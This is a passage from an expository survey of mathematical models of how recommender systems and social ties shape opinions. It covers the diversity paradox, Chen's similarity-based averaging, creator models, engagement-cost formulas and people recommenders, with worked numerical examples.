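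Some studies have reported that recommenders broaden what each person consumes while concentrating total consumption on fewer items, a pattern known as the diversity paradox. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) tested it with simulations that started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories of 366 last.fm users. They ran eight recommenders, six of them forms of collaborative filtering, for two simulated years and retrained them every month. They also varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently, which plays the same role as q in Bressan's model.

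At the end of the two years, the paradox appeared in part. On last.fm, users with higher adoption rates spread their listening more evenly over the artists they played, while total listening became only slightly more concentrated, if at all. On Amazon, individual purchases changed little, but total purchases became more concentrated under most recommenders. Under the recommender that concentrated purchases most, the inequality of sales across items rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, on a scale from 0 (equal) to 1.

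When Barlacchi and colleagues followed users through the two years, they found that each person's consumption became steadily less even at every adoption rate. Higher adoption gave users a more even starting point but did not stop the decline. They conclude that the feedback loop narrows individual consumption in the long run, and that the apparent broadening comes from comparing only the end points.

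The decline was probably due in large part to how the simulated users chose items without the recommender. For these choices, 40% of the candidates came from the user's own favourites and 40% from items popular with everyone, so users would reinforce their past habits even without a recommender. That may be why the decline was about equally steep at every adoption rate.

The measure of evenness covers only the items a person has consumed at least once, so someone who buys one product over and over scores as perfectly even, as does someone who buys a hundred products once each. If the measure ignored the tiny starting counts, a user in Bellina's polarized phase, who ends up clicking on a single item, would look almost perfectly balanced.

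Whether people became more alike depended on the data. On Amazon, the average overlap between two customers' purchases grew throughout the simulation, and under three of the recommenders it was more than twice as high with full adoption as with none. On last.fm it rose by at most about 15%, and an item-based recommender, of the kind that Dandekar and colleagues simplified, lowered it slightly. Popular artists gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came from existing listeners.

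Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to catalogue size. The Amazon data covered 1,448 items and the last.fm data 9,254 artists, so two listeners were much less likely than two shoppers to have anything in common that the software could use. This fits Bellina's model, where people with little overlap have little influence on each other. A local issue such as a road toll produces far fewer news articles than a music site has artists, so readers' records would overlap more. Collaborative filtering would then be more likely to make their reading alike, unless it weighted the closest matches so heavily that it split readers into separate groups.

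## Exposing users to similar users' opinions: Chen and colleagues' model

In Bellina's model, similar users affect one another only through the items they click on. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) models this influence without items. Its recommender shows each user the opinions of similar users, and the user adopts a weighted average of those opinions and their own.

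Chen's model takes nearly the same average as user-based collaborative filtering, but uses it as Ana's next opinion instead of as a prediction of her rating. The model therefore assumes that people come to hold roughly the opinions such software would predict for them.

### The rule

Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1 on each of m items, so user i's opinion xᵢ is a list of m numbers. All users update at the same time:

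xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ s(xᵢ, xⱼ) × xⱼ(t) ÷ Σⱼ s(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sums run over all users, including i, and s is the strength of the connection between two users. The software sets s to zero for pairs who are not similar enough. This is DeGroot averaging, except that the software recalculates the weights from the users' current opinions at every step. Shared interests therefore determine the whole influence network, which changes whenever opinions change.

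Chen and colleagues compare two ways of measuring similarity, each with a threshold θ between 0 and 1. The first uses the straight-line distance between two opinions (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). The strength s is 1 if the distance is at most √m × (1 − θ), and 0 otherwise. Since √m is the largest possible distance, θ = 0 connects everyone and θ = 1 connects only people with identical opinions. The second uses cosine similarity, as Bellina's model does, and sets s to the cosine if it is at least θ, and to 0 otherwise.

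The two measures can give very different results for the same pair of users. Suppose the items are a road toll and a cycle lane, and two users hold the opinions (0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.4). The distance between them is √(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.67, almost half the maximum of 1.41, so the distance version connects them only if θ is at most 0.53. Their cosine similarity is 1, because both users score the toll twice as high as the cycle lane. The cosine version therefore connects them at any threshold, and if there are no other users, both move to (0.5, 0.25) in one step.

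Chen and colleagues include the cosine because distance misses people who have the same pattern of preferences at different strengths. That makes sense for restaurant ratings, where one customer may be a harsher judge than another, but it works less well for opinions on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. If two users' opinions of a toll and a cycle lane are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.4), their cosine is 1, even though the first opposes both plans and the second supports the toll and mildly opposes the cycle lane. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral, the same opinions are (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.6, −0.2), and the cosine is −0.32. The cosine version can therefore treat two people as identical or as opposed depending on which number represents neutrality.

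### Three users and two thresholds

Suppose Ben is at (0.9, 0.1), Ana at (0.7, 0.3) and Dev at (0.1, 0.9), where the first number is support for the toll and the second is support for a rival plan to widen the road. The cosine similarity of Ana and Dev is

(0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (√0.58 × √0.82) = 0.49

The same calculation gives 0.96 for Ana and Ben, and 0.22 for Ben and Dev.

With a threshold of 0.5, the software connects only Ana and Ben. After one step their support for the toll is 0.798 and 0.802, and they settle at (0.8, 0.2). Dev, who sees nobody else's opinion, stays at (0.1, 0.9), so two groups remain.

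With a threshold of 0.4, Ana also has a connection to Dev. Her new support for the toll is (1 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.1) ÷ (1 + 0.96 + 0.49) = 0.66. Dev moves towards Ana, and after one step Dev's similarity to Ben has risen from 0.22 to 0.60, so the software connects them too. The three then come to agree:

| Support for the toll | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
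| Ben | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Ana | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Dev | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Ana makes this agreement possible, because without her Ben and Dev would never see each other's opinions at a threshold of 0.4. A threshold of 0.49 gives the same results as 0.4, so the outcome changes abruptly when the threshold drops from 0.50 to 0.49, with Dev's final support for the toll moving from 0.10 to 0.59.

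### Bounded confidence set by the software

In the distance version, every connection has the same strength, so a user's next opinion is the average of all opinions within a fixed distance. Chen and colleagues note that this is the bounded-confidence rule, which Hegselmann and Krause (2002) made widely known in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*. The difference is that each opinion in Chen and colleagues' model is a list of numbers instead of a single number.

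Chen and colleagues' model uses the same mathematics as Hegselmann and Krause's, but its cut-off is a setting in the software, which never shows people more distant opinions, rather than a reflection of people's own tolerance. A platform could change this setting overnight, but it can't easily change how tolerant people are. Researchers could not tell from records of users' opinions alone which kind of cut-off had produced them.

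Because the rules are the same, known results about bounded confidence apply to the distance version. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II*, prove that opinions stop changing after a finite number of steps, however many items there are. Their proof starts from a general result about averaging with changing weights. Opinions settle if

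- each person always keeps some minimum weight on their own opinion,
- influence always runs both ways, and
- no weight is ever positive but smaller than some fixed amount.

Any two people who keep influencing each other forever must also end up with the same opinion. With n users and equal connections, every positive weight is at least 1/n, so all three conditions hold. Eventually, pairs who don't keep influencing each other have no connection. The others' opinions get so close that everyone in a group sees the same people, and at the next step the whole group moves to the same average opinion and stays there.

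Bhattacharyya, Braverman and colleagues (2012), in *On the Convergence of the Hegselmann-Krause System*, gave the first upper limit on the time this takes that grows only as a power of the number of users, n, whatever the number of items. *An improved energy argument for the Hegselmann-Krause model* (2015) lowered the limit to a multiple of n⁴. According to the survey by Bernardo, Altafini and colleagues (2024), *Bounded confidence opinion dynamics*, the process takes at most 2n⁴ steps, and some starting positions need at least n²/28. For 14 users, these figures are 76,832 and 7 steps, so the upper limit gives little indication of how long a real population would take.

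For the cosine version, Chen and colleagues prove that the largest angle between any two users' opinions never increases, so once the software has connected everyone, as it does after one step in the example with Ana, Ben and Dev, it never separates them again. That opinions settle follows instead from the general result on averaging, because for any θ above 0 the positive weights are all at least θ/n and the connections run both ways. Both versions therefore end either in agreement or in separate groups that agree internally, though under the cosine version members of a group may keep getting closer without ever holding exactly the same opinion, because their weights differ slightly.

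The guarantee depends on two-way connections and a common threshold. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that if people have different thresholds and weights, the network of connections may never settle. Many real recommenders would not meet these conditions. For example, if one shows each user the ten people most similar to them, Ana may be on Dev's list when Dev is not on hers.

### How many groups can remain

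In the distance version, any two groups that remain must be more than √m × (1 − θ) apart, or the software would connect them. Chen and colleagues use this to limit the number of groups. They divide the space of possible opinions into boxes so small that two opinions in the same box are always within the cut-off. Each box can then hold at most one group, and the number of groups is at most

⌊1/(1 − θ) + 1⌋ᵐ

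where the brackets mean rounding down. The number of groups also can't exceed the number of users. The theorem as printed leaves out the exponent m, although the proof includes it. With two items and θ = 0.5, the printed formula allows only three groups. Four users at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are too far apart to influence one another at that threshold, so four groups are possible. The formula with the exponent allows nine, more than twice the true maximum of four.

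In the cosine version, the maximum number of groups is the largest number of directions that can all be more than a certain angle apart. Mathematicians call this the problem of spherical codes, which is related to sphere packing. At θ = 0.5, the groups must be more than 60° apart. With two items, the directions lie on a circle, which has room for five. But opinions between 0 and 1 cover only a quarter of the circle, which has room for two. The exact maximum is hard to calculate when there are many items.

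Chen and colleagues suggest working backwards from these limits to find a threshold below which everyone agrees, but this isn't possible for the distance version. Two users with opposite extreme opinions on every item are beyond each other's cut-off at any θ above 0, so no such threshold can guarantee agreement from every set of starting opinions.

A stricter threshold raises the maximum number of groups, but not always the actual number. Proskurnikov and Tempo simulated 100 people with opinions on one issue, spread between 0 and 1. Loosening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.06 produced eight groups instead of seven, and loosening it from 0.11 to 0.12 produced four instead of three. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) reports that even complete agreement can break down when the threshold is loosened, and that the original paper missed this. A platform that loosened its threshold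 slightly could therefore end up with more groups.

With several items, groups that start apart can merge, which never happens with one item. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and three users are at (0.1, 0.7), (0.1, 0.3) and (0.57, 0.5). At first the software connects only the first two, who both move to (0.1, 0.5). Agreeing on the second item puts them 0.47 from the third user, which is within the cut-off even though they still differ on the first item, so all three agree at the next step.

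### Simulations with Yelp ratings

Chen and colleagues ran simulations using real ratings from Yelp, a site where customers review local businesses, as starting opinions. They rescaled the ratings to lie between 0 and 1. The main distance simulations had 14 users and three businesses. The last column of the table gives the upper limit on the number of groups from the formula with the exponent, or the number of users if that is smaller.

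| Cut-off distance | θ | Result | Upper limit on groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | Nobody's opinion changed | 14 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | Several groups, each in agreement | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | Everyone agreed | 8 |

The first result follows from the rating scale. Two different sets of ratings are at least 0.25 apart, so a cut-off of 0.1 connects only users whose ratings already match. At 0.4, the software initially connects users whose ratings differ by one step of 0.25 on at most two of the three businesses. At 0.9, it connects even users who differ by half the scale on all three.

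With 50 users, the number of groups rose as the threshold became stricter, most steeply as θ approached 1. Chen and colleagues also ran the cosine version with thresholds of 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99, and opinions settled each time. They used randomly generated opinions instead of Yelp ratings to count groups under the cosine version. Oddly, the cosine version gives a similarity of exactly 1 to a user who rates every business 1, the top score, and a user who rates every business 0.25, so they influence each other as much as possible.

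These simulations illustrate the theorems but don't test the model against behaviour. Chen and colleagues use real data only as the starting point and don't compare the simulated changes with later ratings by the same customers.

The number of groups is also an incomplete measure of division. Averaging can't produce opinions outside the initial range, so a strict threshold only preserves existing disagreement. Chen and colleagues describe the result both as greater diversity and as a possible source of filter bubbles. Individuals can still become more extreme. Suppose four people have opinions of 0.10, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.90 on one issue, and the threshold is 0.27. The software connects each moderate with the more committed person on the same side, and the two pairs settle at 0.225 and 0.775. The gap between the two moderates grows from 0.30 to 0.55, while the other two people become more moderate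 and the average distance from neutral stays at 0.275.

In separate simulations, Chen and colleagues trained software to steer eight users towards a chosen target by setting the opinions of two artificial accounts.

### Friends, starting opinions and content

Users in the model influence each other only through similarity. Even if Ben and Dev were brothers who talked every day, neither would affect the other at a threshold of 0.5. Friendships between people who disagree could connect groups that the software keeps apart, much as Ana connects Ben and Dev.

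Some evidence suggests that people online mostly interact with others whose opinions are close to their own. Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, estimated users' opinions from the tone of their posts or the reliability of the links they shared. They compared each user's contacts, meaning the people the user replied to or followed, with the user's contacts in randomly rewired networks. Among Reddit users discussing US politics and Twitter users discussing COVID-19, the range of opinions among a user's contacts was about 0.6 standard deviations narrower than expected by chance. The pattern was strongest in networks of follow links on contentious issues.

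This fits a cut-off, but Luan and colleagues measured who interacted with whom, not whether anyone's opinion changed. The pattern could come from the platform's software, users' own choices or both. Many users' ranges also extended further in one direction, usually towards the opinions most common around them, whereas Chen's threshold is the same in every direction.

The model also leaves out prejudice, the weight people keep giving to their starting opinions, which greatly affects whether it predicts agreement. Suppose Ana, Ben and Dev each give their starting opinions a weight of λ = 0.5, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. With a threshold of 0.4, their support for the toll settles at about 0.64, 0.75 and 0.32, so they move closer but never agree. In Chen's model, people's own opinions count for less as the number of similar users grows. Someone with 999 others within the cut-off gives their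 own opinion a weight of 0.1%, so a single step practically erases it. Bernardo and colleagues describe a proof that, under bounded confidence, everyone who stays connected to a user who never changes, directly or through others, ends up with that user's opinion.

Chen and colleagues' model also leaves out content. Its users see one another's exact opinions on every item and accept them all equally or in proportion to similarity. On a real platform, people see posts, reviews or articles, which they may ignore, misread or click on because they already agree. The model therefore omits confirmation bias, except for what the threshold might represent.

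Chen and colleagues treat a user's ratings as opinions that other users can average into their own. A customer who reads that someone with similar tastes gave a restaurant a low score might decide not to go, but a customer who has already enjoyed a meal there has little reason to lower their own rating. The model doesn't distinguish between these cases because every user starts with an opinion on every item. In real data, most ratings are missing, and collaborative filtering is designed to predict them. It probably influences people most when they have not yet formed an opinion of an item.

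## Recommended content and friends' influence together: models of 2026

Chen's model leaves out friends, prejudice and recommended content. Several models from 2026 combine all three in one rule, usually by adding the feed to the Friedkin–Johnsen model as another source of influence.

Suppose Iris gives a weight of λ = 0.2 to her prejudice of 0.3. She divides the remaining 0.8 between her friends, whose opinions stay at −0.2, and her feed, which always shows content at 0.9.

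| Who gets the remaining 0.8 | Calculation | Iris's long-run opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Feed only | 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Feed and friends equally | 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (−0.2) | 0.34 |
| Friends only | 0.06 + 0.8 × (−0.2) | −0.10 |

The friends hold Iris back only because they disagree with the feed. If they share her prejudice and get the same feed, they move with her. With equal weights, her opinion settles at 0.70, the solution of x = 0.06 + 0.36 + 0.4x. She would also end at 0.70 with no friends if she gave the 0.4 weight to her own current opinion. Like-minded friends with the same feed therefore act like memory in Rossi's single-user model, which slows a change without altering where it ends. Friends tend to be alike, and software that learns from similar users tends to show them similar items, so many real groups of friends may be closer to 0.70 than to 0.34.

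### Users, creators and friends

Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, add creators, the people who make the content, and let them adapt to their audience. Each user i sees one creator's content per step, and each creator j has an opinion cⱼ:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)[Σₖ wᵢₖ xₖ(t) + fᵢ cⱼ(t)]

cⱼ(t+1) = γⱼ cⱼ(0) + (1 − γⱼ)[eⱼ cⱼ(t) + (1 − eⱼ) × (average opinion of j's audience)]

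User i gives weight wᵢₖ to the present opinion of person k, who can be i, and weight fᵢ to the feed. For each user these weights add up to 1. Each creator j also has a prejudice, with weight γⱼ, and gives weight eⱼ to their own present position.

Schüepp and colleagues prove that if every user always sees the same creator, opinions settle. Their theorem also states that the network's influence and the feed's influence are complementary, so that raising one lowers the other. This part is closer to an assumption than a discovery, because the proof relies on the leading terms of the long-run solution, whose weights add up to 1. The remaining terms include content that reaches a user through friends. For example, when Iris's friends are like her, halving the feed's direct weight from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces its total long-run weight only from 0.8 to 0.67.

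The feed divides people most easily when they have no social ties. Suppose two creators hold fixed positions of 0.9 and −0.5, and a greedy recommender shows each user the closer one. A user at 0.30 gets the creator at 0.9, and a user at 0.15 gets the one at −0.5. If both users give their initial opinion a weight of λ = 0.2 and split the rest 60–40 between their current opinion and the feed, they end at 0.67 and −0.25, so the gap between them grows from 0.15 to 0.92. Schüepp and colleagues prove that in such cases the recommender never switches a user to another creator, and each user keeps moving closer to their creator.

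### A recommender that looks along the ties

Their alternative recommender matches content to the average opinion of a user's neighbourhood, which consists of the user and everyone whose influence can reach that user in at most d steps. It finds the creators closest to this average. With d = 0, it is the greedy recommender.

Suppose Ana (0.4) follows Ben (0.8), who follows Dev (−0.8). The software looks for content near 0.4 when d = 0, near 0.6 when d = 1 and near 0.13 when d = 2. Looking further along the ties can therefore make a user's recommended content more extreme at first and then more moderate.

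The recommender uses other people's data, but it finds these people through social ties rather than similar clicks, so it isn't collaborative filtering in the usual sense. It also needs everyone's current opinion as input.

Schüepp and colleagues simulated 600 users and 50 creators with random opinions on two topics. Users with similar opinions were more likely to be connected, and about 11 people influenced each user. At each step, the recommender offered each user five creators and the user picked one, usually a close match. The researchers measured satisfaction by how close the content was to users' opinions, and clustering by how much closer users were to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.

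With d = 0, users gathered into distinct clusters around creators, and the clusters became sharper over time. With d = 6, clustering fell, but satisfaction also fell a lot. With d = 3, clustering dropped sharply while satisfaction remained high. Giving users about 21 influencers instead of 11 reduced clustering even with the greedy recommender.

Schüepp and colleagues also ran a simulation on the real friendship network of 4,039 Facebook users. They divided the network into 34 communities, gave the members of each community similar random opinions, and compared d = 0 with d = 3 after 20 steps. No part of the model is based on measurements of how people respond to friends or to a feed.

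Fewer clusters don't necessarily mean more varied opinions. In a network where everyone's influence can reach everyone else, a large enough d gives all users the same average, so their personal feeds all show the same middling content. That average was neutral in the main simulation only because opinions began with an average near zero, as in Davidson and Ye's simulations.

### An earlier model without friends

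The creators come from an earlier model in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which gives each user and creator a direction, like the hand of a clock but in more dimensions. Content less than 90° from a user's direction pulls the user towards it, and content more than 90° away pushes the user in the opposite direction. Creators likewise move towards the users who like their work and away from those who dislike it. This earlier model has no ties between users and no prejudice.

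Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator always has some chance of reaching every user, and the changes at each step are small enough, either everyone ends up pointing the same way or two groups end up pointing in opposite directions. Adding a little random content, which many platforms do to broaden what users see, guarantees that chance and so leads to this outcome.

A recommender that offers each user only the closest creators can avoid polarization. With 50 creators and ten on each user's list, for example, five separate groups can last indefinitely. Lin and colleagues simulated 100 users and 50 creators in ten dimensions, and measured polarization by the average absolute cosine similarity between creators. It was 1.00 with all 50 creators available, 0.50 with the ten closest and 0.27 with only the closest one. Randomly chosen directions would give about 0.27, so the creators in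 the last case had probably moved very little. They ran similar simulations starting from preferences that a two-tower model had learned from film ratings, but didn't check the later changes against real users.

Schüepp and colleagues add social ties, prejudice and a recommender designed around the ties. They also remove the push away from disliked content, so their users only average opinions. Their more hopeful conclusion about varied content could be due to this change as much as to the ties, because opposing content brings averaging users together but can repel users in Lin's model.

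The two papers also have similar results but opposite interpretations of them. In both, a shorter list of creators produces more clusters. Lin and colleagues call this a gain in diversity, because their worst case is one or two groups. Schüepp and colleagues treat it as the harm their recommender should prevent.

### Estimating influence from clicks

A platform does not usually know its users' opinions or who influences whom. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) presents a recommender that estimates both.

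The design depends on how much one person's content changes another's opinion. Suppose Iris has a single friend, Jon. Both have λ = 0.2, and each puts a weight of 0.4 on the other's opinion and 0.4 on the feed. If the recommender raises only Jon's content by 0.5, Jon's long-run opinion rises by 0.24 and Iris's by 0.10. A recommender that treats users separately misses the effect on Iris. It may, for instance, send strong content to an influential user because that user likes it, without accounting for its effect on their followers.

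Early on, the software makes small random changes to recommendations and estimates how each change affects all users. A neural network estimates opinions from click rates. The software then adjusts each user's content step by step to get more clicks while keeping opinions from becoming extreme.

In simulations with 15 users, this recommender produced a polarization cost about 9.3% lower than a version that ignored ties, and about 1.3% more clicks. The cost counted only opinions beyond 0.5 in either direction. Eight users clicked as Rossi's reader does, and the other seven preferred content close to their own opinion, so recommending moderate content lost fewer clicks. Chandrasekaran and colleagues expect a larger loss of clicks if all users preferred extreme content.

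The design learns from all users together, as collaborative filtering does, but it learns who influences whom instead of who resembles whom. It relies on clicks alone, but only after a training phase. In the simulations, users saw fixed random content for 100 steps in each of 500 training rounds and reported their opinions at the end of each round. This would be hard to do on a real platform.

### A platform's goals as a formula

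The July 2026 paper *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* asks what happens if a platform states its goals as a formula and then follows the formula perfectly. It extends Rossi's loop to n users with opinions on m topics, and time runs continuously. For user i and topic k,

rate of change of xᵢₖ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xⱼₖ − xᵢₖ) + aᵢ(uᵢₖ − xᵢₖ) + (sᵢₖ − xᵢₖ) + (Σₕ Cₖₕ xᵢₕ − xᵢₖ)

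The four terms pull a user's opinion towards friends' opinions, the user's prejudice u, the recommended position s, and a value that depends on the user's views on all topics. The last term lets someone's view of the road toll affect their view of parking charges. It disappears when there is only one topic.

The recommender chooses positions to make a total cost as small as possible over all future time. It earns a reward when the content and the user's opinion are strong and on the same side, which stands in for engagement. It pays penalties for

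- opinions far from neutral,
- opinions far from where they would settle without a recommender,
- strong recommendations,
- recommendations far from the user's present opinion, and
- different recommendations to friends.

The paper describes the last penalty as a way to mimic collaborative filtering, on the assumption that people who interact have similar tastes. The software has exact data on every opinion, tie and prejudice, and doesn't compare users' clicks.

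For one user with a neutral prejudice and one topic, the cost at any moment is

−E·x·s + P·x² + D·x² + K·s² + M·(s − x)²

where E is the weight on engagement and P, D, K and M are the weights on the first four penalties, in the order of the list. This cost is positive for every combination of opinion and recommendation, apart from zero for both, if

(P + D + M)(K + M) > (E + 2M)² ÷ 4

If P and D are 0.5 and K and M are 1, the condition holds as long as E is below 2. Suppose E is 3. The best immediate recommendation is 1.25 times the user's opinion x, and the cost is −1.125x². A user with opinion 0.4 contributes −0.18 and a user with opinion 0.8 contributes −0.72, so more extreme opinions lower the cost even though the formula penalises them. If the prejudice has a weight below 0.25, a recommender that always makes the best immediate choice pushes the opinion up forever.

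### Five ways the formula can fail

The best policy exists and opinions settle if the condition holds. The paper identifies five possible regimes for when it fails. In the table, "cost" means the quadratic part of the cost at a single moment.

| Regime | When it arises | What happens to opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable best policy | The cost can be negative, and some policy achieves the lowest total | At least one opinion, or combination of opinions, grows without limit |
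| No best policy | The cost can be negative, and policies can approach the lowest total but never reach it | There is no best outcome to predict, because a better policy always exists |
| Growth without a penalty | The cost is never negative, but it is zero for some growing opinions | The recommender lets these opinions grow |
| Instability despite a correction | Prejudices are not neutral, and a constant adjustment can account for them, but the policy was already unstable | The same growth continues |
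| No possible correction | Prejudices push opinions in a direction in which the policy exerts no pull either way, so no constant adjustment works | The method gives no policy at all |

In a version of the paper's example without a penalty, the cost on each of two topics is (s − 3x)², where s is the recommendation and x is the user's opinion. The recommender reduces this cost to zero by always recommending three times the user's opinion. The user's prejudice is too weak to prevent this from driving both opinions up without limit.

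In the regime with no best policy, the recommender can always lower its total cost by letting the user become moderate more slowly. In the paper's example, a policy that lets the user's opinion fade towards neutral at rate ε has a total cost of (−1 + ε/2) times the square of the starting opinion. For a user who starts at 0.4, the total is −0.152 if ε is 0.1 and −0.159 if ε is 0.01. But if the opinion never fades, the total is 0, which is worse than either.

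In an example with ten users, all friends with one another, every user's prejudice on the first topic is positive, and the average is 0.63. Under the best policy, friendship holds the group together, so the differences between users on this topic settle at fixed values. The group still becomes more extreme, with its average growing by about 65% per unit of time.

The penalty for showing friends different things wouldn't prevent this, because it is zero when everyone gets the same content. If the ten friends have the weights from the single-user example and the penalty on different recommendations has a weight of 1, the same algebra shows that the cost stays positive for disagreements between friends as long as E is below about 3.7. For a shift that all ten share, the limit is still 2. Between those values, division within the group raises the cost, but the whole group becoming extreme lowers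 it.

The paper's examples are algebraic constructions, with no weights taken from data. The model also puts no upper limit on opinions or recommendations. On a scale from −1 to 1, a platform couldn't recommend three times an opinion of 0.4, because that would be 1.2, and the growth would stop at the end of the scale. The paper leaves such limits to later work.

### Staying in the safe range

Mariano and Frasca's follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), designs recommenders for weights that satisfy the positivity condition. The problem then splits into two calculations. One finds the best long-run opinions and recommendations, and the other finds how strongly to correct any departure from them.

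The long-run calculation is easy for one user. Suppose the prejudice is 0.5 with a weight of 1, and the penalties are as before, so that the safe range for E ends at 2. Opinion and recommendation must then satisfy s = 2x − 0.5, and minimizing the cost gives:

| Weight on engagement, E | Recommended position | Long-run opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1.9 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

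Without a recommender, the opinion would stay at 0.5. When E exceeds about 1.67, the best policy makes the user's opinion more extreme than 0.5, even though the condition holds. The condition guarantees that opinions settle, but the values they settle at depend on the platform's weights.

The best policy for a network may need everyone's current opinion to choose each user's content, so Mariano and Frasca also design policies that use only the opinions of a chosen set of people for each user, such as those nearby in the network. They compare these with the unrestricted policy on a simulated network with communities and find that using less information reduces performance somewhat. This resembles the choice of d in Schüepp's recommender, but the restriction is meant to limit the information the software needs, while d sets how far the content departs from the user's own view.

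### One message for everyone

The models so far assume that content pulls on a user in proportion to its distance from the user's opinion, or push the user away. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, use a pull that fades with distance. Everyone's next opinion is

xᵢ(t+1) = a × (weighted average of i's own and friends' opinions) + (1 − a) × sᵢ·exp(−κ(sᵢ − xᵢ)²)

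where sᵢ is the recommended position and κ measures how quickly people discount distant content. With κ = 4, a recommendation 0.2 away from the user's opinion keeps 85% of its strength, and one 0.8 away keeps 8%. This is a smooth form of bounded confidence.

Suppose a platform wants everyone to move towards 1 and sends all users the same position s. A weak message works. If s is 0.5, everyone ends at 0.5 wherever they started. Above a threshold, which is about 0.78 for κ = 4, a second stable outcome appears. For a group whose members already agree, solving the formula gives:

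| Position sent to everyone | Possible long-run opinions | Starting opinion above which the group reaches the message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any |
| 0.8 | 0.8 or 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 or 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 or 0.02 | 0.70 |

A group at 0.3 therefore rises to 0.5 if the message is 0.5 but falls to 0.05 if the message is 0.9. In a simulation with 20 users on a random network, Grünter and colleagues also found that a broadcast at 0.9 could end in either outcome, depending on where opinions started. They suspect that lasting disagreement is impossible in this model if friends' weight is large enough, but they haven't proved it.

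The low outcome depends on how the formula treats a rejected message. When the content is too distant from a user's opinion, the second term falls to about zero, which is also the neutral opinion. A user who ignores the message therefore moves towards neutral instead of keeping their opinion. If a is 0.5, all the users are at −0.8 and the message is 0.9, they move to −0.4 in one step, although they have practically rejected the message. If people who rejected a message kept their opinion, a group in agreement would always move towards the message, however slowly, and the low outcome would disappear. Experiments would have to show which response is more realistic.

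Personal recommendations avoid the problem. Grünter and colleagues show that the quickest way to bring everyone to 1 is to send each user the position with the strongest effect at that moment, which is

x/2 + √(x²/4 + 1/(2κ))

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With κ = 4, a user at −0.8 gets content at 0.13, a user at 0.3 gets 0.53 and a user at 0.7 gets 0.85. Each message is closer to 1 than the user's present view, by 0.93 for the first user but only 0.15 for the last. They prove that this policy brings everyone to 1 from any starting opinions, whatever the pattern of friendships, provided the network is connected and influence between friends is mutual.

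The policy needs only each user's own opinion and κ, so it uses no collaborative data. If the platform is unsure of κ, it should assume the highest plausible value, because content that is too distant can fail, while content that is too close only slows the process. In a simulation where the true value was 7, the policy worked when the platform assumed 10 but not when it assumed 3.

Nothing here comes from data either, and κ = 4 is only illustrative. Grünter and colleagues leave prejudice to later work, but including it would make a large difference. Iris, who gives a weight of 0.2 to a prejudice of 0.3, could never hold an opinion above 0.86, even if all her friends and everything in her feed were at 1.

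## Recommending people to follow: models in which the network changes

The friendships in Schüepp's model stay the same whatever the feed shows, but a link recommender, such as Facebook's "People You May Know", changes who is friends with whom. In an averaging model, this means changing the weights wᵢⱼ. A user who gains one friend and loses another hears a different mix of opinions, even if nobody has changed their mind.

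### How the software picks a candidate

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe favour the road toll, each with an opinion of 0.6, and Dev, Finn and Gita oppose it, each with an opinion of −0.6. Ben is friends with Ana and Chloe. Dev, Finn and Gita are all friends with one another, and Dev is also friends with Ana and Chloe. The software can suggest Chloe, Finn or Gita to Ana. Four common ways of scoring them give:

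| Score | Chloe | Finn | Gita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours (friends shared with Ana) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Jaccard index | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that a two-step random walk from Ana ends there | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Difference from Ana's opinion | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The Jaccard index of two people is the number of friends they share divided by the number of people who are friends with either. A random walk moves from Ana to one of her friends, then to one of that friend's friends. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2021) describes two refinements, both of which Dandekar simplified for books. Personalized PageRank takes longer walks that keep restarting from the user. SALSA, which Twitter used for its "Who to Follow" suggestions, uses such walks to find the accounts closest to the user, then scores the accounts that those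 follow.

Chloe has the highest value on all four scores, but only the last uses opinions. She ranks first on the others because friendships cluster within groups, although one of the two friends she shares with Ana is Dev, who opposes the toll.

### One rewiring step

Many of these models assume that Ana accepts the suggestion and then drops one of her old friends at random. Suppose her next opinion is the plain average of her own and her friends' opinions. Before the change, that average is 0.2, and two friendships connect the groups. Afterwards:

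| New friend | Ana drops Dev | Ana drops Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe | Opinion 0.6, one tie between groups | Opinion 0.2, two ties |
| Finn or Gita | Opinion 0.2, two ties | Opinion −0.2, three ties |

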